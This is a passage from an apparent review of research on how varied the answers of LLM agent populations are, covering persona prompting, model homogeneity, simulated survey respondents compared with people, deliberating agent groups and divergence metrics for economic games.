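Yao checked 398 of the extracted statements by hand and accepted 98.2% as genuine opinions from the answers. The check didn't measure how many opinions the extraction missed. When a second language model extracted opinions from the same answers, its lists overlapped with the first model's by 57% on average, but the ranking of the experimental conditions hardly changed.

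### How much detail a persona needs

Yao's study used 100 questions that real people had asked a chatbot about topics such as capitalism, religion and whether AI image generators steal art. Seven models from seven companies, including DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, answered them. In the basic set-up, 20 copies of a model each answered every question once.

The copies either had no persona or played the same 20 people at one of four levels of detail. At the first level, one persona was described only as an elementary school teacher. At the second, she was Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman who taught in Atlanta. The third level added her education, income, religion and politics, and the fourth added a biography of about 150 words. The table averages Yao's results over the seven models, with Vendi scores calculated from samples of equal size.

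| Persona | Mean distance between opinions | Effective number of opinions (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 22.5 |
| Occupation only | 0.659 | 30.5 |
| With name, age, race, gender and place | 0.652 | 29.1 |
| With education, income, religion and politics | 0.655 | 29.8 |
| With a biography | 0.672 | 31.7 |

One sentence about an occupation produced about four-fifths of the total gain in distance. Adding a name and demographic details reduced the distance for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, but increased it for DeepSeek and Llama. Yao suggests that an occupation evokes many associations, while a list of demographic attributes may narrow the answers to a stereotype. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it added the name and demographic details all at once.

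Assigning occupations increased the mean distance by 0.028 to 0.085, much more than simpler methods did. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased it by at most 0.004 in any model, though Yao didn't test temperatures above 1.0, which could have a larger effect. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives increased it by at most 0.015. Giving copies one of five personality descriptions, such as "analytical" or "skeptical", produced a little over a third of the gain from occupations.

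### Interviews and group discussions

Yao also varied how the copies gave their opinions. In the interview format, each copy answered the question and then twice received the prompt "What else do you think about this topic?" In the discussion format, five copies talked for three rounds and could read everything the others had said.

Across the six models tested in all three formats, the mean distance without personas was 0.603 for single answers, 0.642 for discussions and 0.655 for interviews. Assigning 20 occupations as personas raised the distance for single answers to 0.667. The two follow-up questions in the interviews therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain from occupations, without making any copy different from the others. A wide range of opinions is weak evidence that a population contains many different agents, since one agent can express a wide range when asked follow-up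 questions.

Personas added fewer new kinds of opinion when the copies could read what the others wrote. In samples of equal size, full biographies increased the number of opinion clusters by 46% for single answers and 82% for interviews, but by only 15% for discussions. The interview figure is probably too high, because Yao interviewed 20 copies with personas and only five without.

Asking groups for more variety didn't increase the effective number of opinions. In a separate test with DeepSeek, this number over the last two rounds was 26.7 for groups given a neutral instruction, 21.7 for groups told to seek agreement, and 26.0 for groups told to bring out disagreements. Groups told to add viewpoints that nobody had raised expressed more opinions than the neutral groups, but their effective number was lower, at 23.4. Yao suggests that the copies added small variations on points already under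 discussion.

### Overlap between groups of copies

Yao claims that interviews and discussions produce largely different opinions. When the same five personas took part in both, an average of 79% of the opinion clusters from one format had no close match in the other. Splitting a single condition randomly in half also left 29% of clusters unmatched, so Yao subtracts this baseline and concludes that roughly half of each format's opinions are missing from the other.

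The 29% comes from copies without personas, whose opinions lay closer together. Other results in the study suggest that this figure is too low for copies with biographies. Each interview starts with the prompt used for single answers, so the interviews contain a fresh set of single answers from the same five personas, plus two rounds of extra opinions. Yet on average, 76% of the clusters from the original single answers had no match anywhere in the interviews. The first round used the same format as the original answers, so the format can't explain this, and most of the 76% must be ordinary variation between two runs of the same prompts.

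Larger sets of opinions match more often, so the right minimum for comparing interviews with discussions is probably somewhat below 76%. Yao didn't measure this minimum, and until someone does, the 79% is poor evidence that the two formats elicit different opinions.

The same problem affects Yao's advice to use more personas instead of more detailed ones. When Yao split the 20 personas into groups of five, an average of 73% of one group's clusters had no match in another group. In the same six models, 79% of the clusters from five personas had no match when those same five personas answered again in the interviews. By this measure, five new personas contributed no more new opinions than the original five did on a second attempt, so the comparison needed to detect stable differences between agents shows none here. The personas may still differ, because a measure that leaves most opinions unmatched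 even between repeated runs can easily miss a real difference.

### Similar answers from different models

Yao's groups all used one model at a time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give different answers to open-ended requests. They chose 100 requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page or describing a range of phone cases. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times at temperature 1.

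In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so changing the model often made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that a team of different models may still lack diversity if the models' training overlaps.

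Ten answers with a pairwise similarity of 0.8 have a Vendi score of 2.4. If using ten different models reduces the similarity to 0.76, which is near the middle of the range between models, the score rises to 2.7, a gain of about a third of an effective output.

These scores are hard to interpret without a reference point. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but they describe this only as a guide to the scale. Answers to the same request would share many words even if two people wrote them.

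Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better comparison. They took answers shared by Jiang and colleagues and selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

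Ten answers with a pairwise similarity of 0.7, roughly the level for different ideas, have a Vendi score of only 3.2. The rise from 2.4 to 2.7 closes more than a third of the gap if 3.2 is the benchmark, rather than the theoretical maximum of ten. Mixing models may therefore reduce repetition more than the raw similarities suggest, though most of it remains.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and label each comparison. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. There was no real second group, so the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the plot suggested, and using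 43 models did little to prevent this concentration.

Time was an unusually favourable topic for the argument, because it drew some of the least varied answers when Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 12 topics. The river is also an ancient metaphor for time, so a crowd of people might choose it nearly as often as the models do.

### Groups that write research proposals

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how a group's organisation affects the variety of its ideas. In each session, a group of agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic in AI research and turned the discussion into one proposal. Each type of group held 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. The Vendi score therefore measures how much the proposals differ between sessions, not how many independent agents took part in one session.

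Groups of early-career researchers without a leader produced the most diverse proposals, with a score of 8.08. Teams of experts from different fields produced the least diverse, with a score of 4.65. The proposals from groups with a senior leader were also very similar to one another, as were those from groups with no assigned roles. A language model rated the expert teams' proposals slightly higher for overall quality than the early-career groups' proposals (8.50 versus 7.88 out of 10).

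These groups differed in personas and communication structure, so the scores alone can't show which mattered. When Chen and colleagues put senior personas in a group of equals, its proposals were more varied than those of junior personas in the same structure. Seniority alone therefore didn't reduce variety, and the researchers attribute the reduction to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

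Groups whose members wrote down their ideas before talking began with more variety than groups that started with an open discussion. Groups that split into random subgroups kept criticising each other's ideas for longer. Chen and colleagues then crossed personas with communication structures in a two-by-two experiment and repeated the work with GPT-5.1. They report that the structures ranked in the same order, but GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every persona and structure they tried.

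In a follow-up, the groups combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking of the group types again stayed the same, so a badly organised group can lose the variety that different models might bring. The unchanged ranking doesn't show whether the mixed groups were more varied overall.

Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues calculate efficiency by dividing the score by the number of agents, and report that it fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The scores count proposals from many sessions, so these ratios are not the share of agents that were independent. If the scores counted independent agents, three agents could not have scored more than 3.

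### Choosing personas that are far apart

The personas in these studies came from ordinary lists of occupations or research roles. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, make the strongest case that better persona sets can increase variety. One of their methods embeds a pool of existing personas and selects the set in which the two closest members are as far apart as possible. A second method produces personas outside the pool by repeatedly asking a language model to rewrite personas so that they move into empty regions of the embedding space.

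They tested the resulting sets on the Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a tin can. The rewritten personas increased response diversity by 78.8% compared with a prompt without a persona. A language model judge also scored the responses 26.1% higher for originality and 13.9% higher for overall creativity, and 98.5% of the uses were valid. Adding the personas to a prompt already optimised for creativity increased diversity by 18.6%.

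Some of the 78.8% would probably have appeared with any set of personas, as Yao's occupations suggest. A second test controls for this by comparing the rewritten personas with randomly chosen ones. On requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the rewritten personas produced nearly twice as much separation between responses. The choice of personas therefore matters, at least for Gemma-4-31B, the only model Moon and colleagues tested. The personas didn't depend on the task, so the same set could be used for many requests.

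Wide spacing makes a set of personas less representative of a real population. Moon and colleagues measured how much of the original pool lay close to at least one chosen persona. The share was 59% for random personas, 0.5% for the widely spaced selection and 0.2% for the rewritten personas. The last two sets consist almost entirely of unusual characters, so they may be terrible for predicting what customers will say, even if they are excellent for brainstorming.

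*Breaking Homogeneity* uses embeddings both to space out the personas and to measure the responses, so some of the extra distance could come from vocabulary that a persona brings into its answers. The higher originality scores suggest that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. It is also uncertain how well the gains would carry over to other models. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several other ways of increasing variety and found that their benefits were generally small, varied between models and often came with worse analogies.

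### Comparisons with people

None of the four main studies described here compares the variety of its models' answers with that of people's answers to the same questions. Yao's human annotators, for example, only judged text that models had written. The studies can therefore show that one prompt or team produces more variety than another, but not that a population of copies gives less varied answers than a group of people.

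Collecting a human baseline has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human responses to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses and discarded the results.

Other studies have collected human answers, and most find that people's answers vary more than models' do. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), 245 of 253 pairs of different models gave answers more alike than those of two people. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Only about three people answered each prompt. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on Reddit for the same prompts, and the human stories were consistently less alike. People who write fiction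 for Reddit may be more inventive than the general public.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) provides the closest test of persona prompts. Models simulated the individual people who had written a set of metaphors, and every simulated collection was less varied than every human collection, including those by people who had used AI to find ideas. Raising the temperature narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and made the text less fluent.

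*emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With embeddings that represent meaning, the Vendi scores were similar, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With embeddings that represent writing style, the scores were 3.3 for people and 1.6 for models. Differences between the many topics probably account for most of the 89.0 and the 83.8, so the similarity of these two scores is weak evidence that people and models had equally varied ideas about any one topic.

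### Whether embeddings match human judgements of variety

Chen and colleagues report the best agreement between embedding-based measures and human judgments. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which groups had written them, and chose the more varied set in each pair. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases, and mean pairwise distance in 81%. Like Su and colleagues' benchmark, this result supports using the Vendi score to rank sets of texts by variety, but not to count the ideas in them.

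Yao's human check was less encouraging. In 84 judgements, annotators compared an answer from a copy given only an occupation with an answer from the same persona with demographic details added. They found a broader range of viewpoints in the occupation-only answer 38% of the time and in the more detailed persona's answer 29%, and most of the rest were ties. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is consistent with the finding that demographic details add little.

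Annotators favoured the occupation-only answers over the full-biography answers by 44% to 27%, whereas mean distance had been higher for the biographies in most models. The gap between the annotators' percentages could also be due to chance, and they were told to ignore biographical details that added no new point. They compared single answers, while the distances in the main study covered all the opinions from 20 copies, so the check tests whether one persona gives a broad answer, not whether 20 personas differ from each other.

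Schaeffer and colleagues found a clearer case in which the diversity of embeddings rose much more than the diversity of ideas. They told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the effective rank of each model's response embeddings rose from 17.4 to 28.9. When a language model sorted the responses by central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the sorting model also left many more responses unclassified, which makes the count uncertain.

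Every copy in that test had the same poet persona, so the extra spread came from the wording of the prompt. Yao's study has no condition in which all 20 copies share one occupation, so some of its gain from occupations could also come from the prompt's wording.

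## Questionnaires given to simulated and human populations

Questionnaires let researchers compare a population of agents with a population of people, which most studies of open-ended answers don't do. Every agent and every person answers the same questions by choosing from the same options, so the comparison doesn't require embeddings. Many surveys also record enough about each respondent for researchers to build a matching agent and compare their answers.

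A single diversity score may miss some of the ways a simulated population can go wrong. In this invented example, four people rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. Each cell gives one pair of ratings.

| Population | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Too little variation | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Variation of the wrong kind | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
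| Variation that doesn't match the individual | 1, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 1 |

The agents with too little variation rank the people correctly but avoid the ends of the scale. The agents with the wrong kind of variation give each statement ratings as spread out as the real ones, but those that accept one statement always accept the other, so two of the four real viewpoints are missing. The last row contains exactly the real answers but assigns them to the wrong people, so it describes the population perfectly but is useless for predicting what person 1 thinks. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses this kind of shuffling to show that matching the average and spread of human answers is a weaker result than matching individuals.

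### Too little variation

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built "digital twins" of 1,784 people. Each twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article on social media.

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the twins' standard deviation was 63% of the human one on the median item. In two other datasets, the figures were 58% and 49%. In a fourth, where GPT-3 simulated respondents to a survey about the 2016 US election, the figure was 99%, but that comparison covered only four items.

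A higher temperature doesn't seem to make agents' answers as varied as people's. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, based personas on 2,414 respondents to the Turkish World Values Survey. The spread of the agents' answers stayed at about half the human spread at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. When Özkan instead asked three models to state the whole population's distribution in one answer, the spreads were 26% to 37% wider than the human one. Özkan also had agents with individual personas vote in a past national election. They gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, compared with the 42.6% it had actually won. The survey had recorded little about the candidates or party identity, so supporters of rival parties could look alike in the prompts.

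Simulated populations can also get the average wrong, which limits how many real respondents they can replace. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 human standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people, but they treat 0.352 as a root-mean-square error when it is a mean absolute error. Measured by mean absolute error, the twins' average is about as accurate as the average of five people. Adding more twins can't reduce the error much, because it is a bias they share.

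Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn this idea into an effective number. They take questions with known human answers and compute a confidence interval for the human average from k simulated answers, widened by a fixed factor C. As k grows, the interval shrinks around the model's own average and starts to exclude the human average. They choose the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all questions, and divide it by C to get the effective human sample size. This number measures how accurately a model reproduces human averages on questions like those tested. A population of identical agents that all gave the human average would score well despite having no variety.

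Matching human averages is also weak evidence that a model matches the rest of the distribution. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to simulate a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. The models followed the general pattern across conditions, but none predicted the distribution of quantities bought better than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every condition.

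### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's complete set of answers as a point in a space with one dimension per item, and compare the distribution of simulated points with that of human points. They use complete sets because the spread of answers on each item doesn't show how a person's answers combine.

Eight models each played the same 1,144 personas, which were built from 26 attributes, including age, occupation, politics, hobbies and a level for each of five personality traits. As each persona, the models took a 44-item personality test, rating statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The human reference was 2,058 people in the US who had taken the same test. Three measures describe how each population's answers are distributed.

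Coverage measures how much of the human cloud the agents reach. Each person's point is the centre of a sphere that extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and coverage is the proportion of these spheres that contain at least one agent.

Uniformity measures whether the agents are spread out or bunched together. Xiao and colleagues use the Hopkins statistic:

H = P / (P + G)

P is the total distance from a set of random points to their nearest agents, and G is the total distance from an equally large sample of agents to their nearest other agents. If the agents are scattered at random, P and G are about equal and H is about 0.5. If the agents form tight clusters, G is small and H approaches 1. If they form a regular grid, H moves towards 0.

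Complexity estimates how many dimensions the cloud has around a typical point. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ. The estimate for one point, called its local intrinsic dimensionality, is

1 / (average of ln(rₖ/rᵢ))

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and the average runs over the k − 1 nearest ones.

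The next table gives the personality test results. "Answer options used" is the inverse Simpson index of the answers to each item, averaged over items, with a maximum of 5. The last two columns show how closely agents followed their assigned personality traits. The last four models are designed for role-play.

| Population | Coverage | H | Complexity | Answer options used | Correlation of assigned and measured traits | Gap between "high" and "low" personas |
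|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
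| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – | – |

Each measure can mislead on its own. Xiao and colleagues draw a line that winds through a cloud of human responses and has a coverage of 0.89, although it has only one dimension. Qwen3-4B, a real model, has a milder form of this problem, with the highest coverage but only half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her has the opposite problem. Its agents are evenly scattered and their answers are more complex than people's, so it would look like the best model on those two measures. Its coverage, however, shows that its agents almost never answer as people do. A population that answered at random would also have an H of about 0.5 and high complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her also followed its personas least, so much of its variety may be noise.

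Human coverage is 1.00 by definition, because every person lies inside their own sphere. A second sample of people would be a fairer reference. If each sphere extended to the fifth nearest neighbour, 1,144 new people drawn from the same population would have a coverage of about 0.89. Qwen3-4B's coverage of 0.80 is not far below that, but the other models are well below it.

The gap remained when Xiao and colleagues increased the sample from 50 to 1,100 personas. Coverage and complexity rose only a little, and H moved further from 0.5. Training for role-play lowered coverage in both model families where they could compare models before and after. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 for CoSER-Qwen-32B.

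Part of the clustering may come from the personas. Each one specified a low, neutral or high level for each of the five traits that the test measures. An agent that followed its persona closely would answer all the items about one trait alike, so the answers would form clusters and vary along roughly five dimensions. Seven of the eight models have a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it received the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, so the invented personas may not fully explain the clustering.

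The results also depended heavily on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most clustered model on the personality test, where 83.7% of its answers were the neutral 3. On 131 moral dilemmas, its answers had the highest complexity of any model (45.3), and it used 4.27 of the five options. Qwen3-4B had the lowest complexity on the dilemmas (15.1), and all its personas gave the same answer to 17 of them. The dilemmas had no human reference, so a complexity of 45 could be too high.

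Noise was easier to measure in the self-introductions, because each persona wrote three. For MiniMax-M2-Her, 83% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and length was between texts by the same persona. The model's introductions varied widely, but little of the variation reflected consistent differences between personas.

### Variation of the wrong kind

The models that followed their personas most closely exaggerated the differences between those personas. The last column of the table gives the gap in trait scores between "high" and "low" personas, measured in standard deviations within each group. Every model with a correlation above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6. Xiao and colleagues compare this with gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups such as men and women, but the members of those groups weren't selected for the trait. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average scores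 of the top and bottom thirds on the test are 4.1 within-group standard deviations apart. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap of 4.2 is unremarkable, but Qwen3-32B's 13.7 is still extreme.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same tendency in attitudes. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 attributes, then asked the models 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. The table breaks down the variance of the answers, with the total human variance set to 1.

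| | Variance explained by persona | Other variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variation is fairly close to the human total, but the 31 attributes account for most of Gemini's variation and only a minority of the human variation. People with the same profile disagree with one another far more than agents with the same profile do.

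The agents varied more than people on some questions, such as whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn. Both models' answers to that question depended so strongly on the persona that its attributes alone produced 1.22 times the entire human variance. Most of this effect in GPT-5-mini came from a single line in the prompt about following rules. GPT-5-mini's agents varied less than people on interest in politics, where 88.6% of them were "quite interested", compared with 33.2% of people. These opposite errors partly cancel when averaged over the questionnaire.

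Suchecki and Florès also computed the participation ratio from correlations between questions, which counts independent dimensions of opinion instead of agents. The 15 questions had 9.67 effective dimensions among people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Knowing some of an agent's answers therefore reveals more about its other answers than it would for a person.

But some of the human figure is probably noise. People misread questions and change their minds, which weakens the correlations between their answers and so raises the participation ratio. In a different survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, people's answers to the same question about four weeks apart had a correlation of 0.61. If the European answers were equally noisy, the human figure without noise would be about 6. Removing the noise in GPT-5-mini's repeated answers would also lower its figure, to about 4. The gap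 would remain but be much smaller.

Other studies have found that simulated respondents combine opinions differently from people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several studies in which models failed to reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different survey questions, and one in which an ordinary statistical model matched the best language models.

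### Variation that does not match the individual

Peng and colleagues tested whether their twins resembled the right people by correlating the twins' answers with their human counterparts' answers across people, separately for each outcome. The average correlation was 0.197. Copies given only demographic information reached 0.145, so hundreds of further answers about each person added little.

Individual accuracy looks much better but is easy to misinterpret. The twins scored 74.8%, where 100% is an exact match and 0% is an error as wide as the response scale. Copies with no personal information scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. On the 133 outcomes that Ahn and colleagues could compare, predicting the human average for everyone scored 76.9%, while the best version of the twins scored 75.8%. Calculating that average requires the human answers that a simulation is supposed to replace,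 but the result shows that high accuracy doesn't require knowledge of the individual.

The best guesses about people's answers should vary less than the answers themselves, so low variation isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to predict individuals. With a correlation of 0.2 between guesses and answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error would be only one-fifth as spread out as the human answers. The twins' answers were about three-fifths as spread out, so most of the differences between twins didn't correspond to differences between their humans.

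Noise in people's answers explains only part of the low correlation. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to split the variance in how people differed from each question's average answer. About 39% was noise, 6% was a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers in general, and the remaining 55% was stable but specific to the question, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

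Training on human answers made the twins' answers more varied but not more accurate. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the median spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variance the model explained in people's question-specific answers fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. A comparison of spread alone would have overstated how closely the fine-tuned twins matched the participants.

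Asking the same agent again doesn't supply the missing individual differences either. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times with the same persona, and the variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the human variance that the personas left unexplained. This variance is random, so even at 100% it could not have made an agent resemble a particular person.

### Groups that deliberate

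A simulated population can also start with enough variety, but its opinions can then change differently from people's. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) compared groups of five agents with human citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. Participants rated statements about the issue and ranked possible policies before and after a discussion. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between the standardised answers of each pair of participants.

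Diversity, measured as a distance, started at 18.8 in the human assemblies, about 6.5 in groups of copies, and about 9.5 in mixed-model groups. Variance depends on the square of distance, so the copies had roughly an eighth of the human variance and the mixed groups a quarter. The copies received the same prompt and ran at temperature 0, so the fact that they differed at all is more surprising than their low diversity relative to people. Discussion lowered human diversity by 1.2 but slightly raised the copies' diversity.

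In a pilot experiment, Flechtner sorted the human participants into five clusters for each topic based on their answers, then created a persona from each cluster's most distinctive opinions. Each group received one persona from each cluster. Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the 18.8 for humans.

The method makes such an overshoot likely. On two of the three pilot topics, at least one cluster contained only one person, yet its persona got a fifth of the seats in every group. The human figure is also an average over all 12 topics.

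The extra diversity didn't make the agents change their opinions the way people did. In the human assemblies on the pilot topics, agreement on the policies rose by 0.104 and agreement on the statements by 0.077. Among the persona-prompted agents, agreement on the statements rose by a similar 0.066, but agreement on the policies did not change. Flechtner suggests that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies, while people did the reverse. The prompt also told agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently", which may have discouraged them from changing their minds, although that doesn't explain why only the policy rankings didn't change. The pilot covered only 60 discussions with two models, so the result needs replication.

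### Opinions and errors

These results don't show whether the agents make independent errors, because most of the questions have no right answer. A conservative persona and a liberal one may disagree about immigration but misread the same contract in the same way. People who share an outlook may also make different arithmetic mistakes.

In a survey, the closest equivalent to an error is the difference between the simulated and human averages. Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from different companies, but their averages deviated from the human one in the same direction on 12 of Suchecki and Florès's 15 questions. Both overstated interest in politics, for example, and worry about climate change. Mixing the two models would not have removed these deviations. But the deviations concern how well the models imitate Europeans, and a model that imitates people badly could still judge facts well.

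Some of the mega-study's questions had right answers, and Peng and colleagues report that the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on those, unlike the people they were imitating. Personal histories that changed the twins' opinions therefore did little to reproduce human gaps in knowledge. The twins made too few errors on these questions for us to tell whether their errors were independent. A suitable test would give the same persona-prompted agents both an opinion questionnaire and factual questions hard enough that they get some wrong.

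## Estimates, games and choices compared with human groups

In an economic game, agents choose between actions with different payoffs instead of reporting what they think, as they do in a questionnaire. Economists have tested people on such games for decades, so researchers can put copies of a language model in the same situations and compare their choices with people's. The copies' winnings are imaginary, but a researcher can repeat a game many times and record how often each copy takes each action.

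### The distance between two agents

Behavioural divergence is the distance between two agents' distributions of actions. It is zero for two agents that each cooperate 70% of the time, even if their choices often differ.

The simplest distance is total variation. For each action, take the difference between the two agents' probabilities, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

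TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each agent with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It measures how much one observed action reveals about which of the two agents took it. Here are three pairs of agents in a game with two actions, cooperate and refuse:

| How often the two agents cooperate | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
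|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| 100% and 70% | 0.30 | 0.117 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0.693 (the maximum) |

The first two pairs have the same total variation, but the second pair has nearly twice the divergence of the first, because in the second pair a single refusal proves that the agent is the one that cooperates 70% of the time.

When the actions are amounts of money, both measures ignore how far apart the amounts are. An agent that always gives away $50 and one that always gives away $49 have a total variation of 1. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is $1 in this case.

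For a whole population, a researcher can also calculate the share of variance that comes from differences between agents. Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half 60%. The average is 75%, so a single choice has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The agents' cooperation rates have variance 0.15² = 0.0225, which is 12% of the total. The other 88% is variation within each agent from round to round.

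All these measures need many observations per agent. If two identical agents each cooperate with probability 0.7 and a researcher watches each for ten rounds, the measured total variation will average about 0.16, although the true value is 0.

### System Neural Diversity

Researchers who train teams of robots have turned such distances into a score for a whole team. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, average the distance d(i, j) over all pairs of n agents:

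SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

The distance d(i, j) is the Wasserstein distance between two agents' action distributions given the same observation, averaged over all the observations used. In one simulation, four robots learned to drive to assigned goals. They learned four different behaviours when each had a different goal, and the score fell close to zero when all four shared one goal.

The score measures how different the agents are, not how many different agents there are. If every pair is at distance 1, two agents score 1 and so do a thousand. Adding duplicates lowers the score. Two types of agent at distance 1 score 1 with one agent of each type, 0.67 with two of each, and about 0.5 with five hundred of each. If distances run from 0 to 1, the score can be converted into an effective number with Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 formula, using 1 minus the distance as the similarity:

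effective number = 1 / (1 − SND × (n − 1)/n)

This gives 2 for the population of two types, however many duplicates it contains.

Repeated samples of one model score 0 because they share a single distribution. The score for persona-prompted copies depends on whether the persona counts as part of the agent or as part of what the agent observes. Bettini and colleagues faced a similar question with robots that shared one neural network but behaved differently because their sensors gave them different information. In a task where two robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap, robots with a shared network did as well as robots with separate networks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the robots with separate networks coped better. Persona-prompted copies may be similarly fragile, since only their prompts differ, but results from simulated robots alone are not enough to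 show this.

### The money request game

In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 does best to ask for 19, one who expects the other to reason that way does best to ask for 18, and so on. The choice suggests how many steps ahead a player has thought. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models and compared the results with the choices of 108 people, who typically asked for 17.

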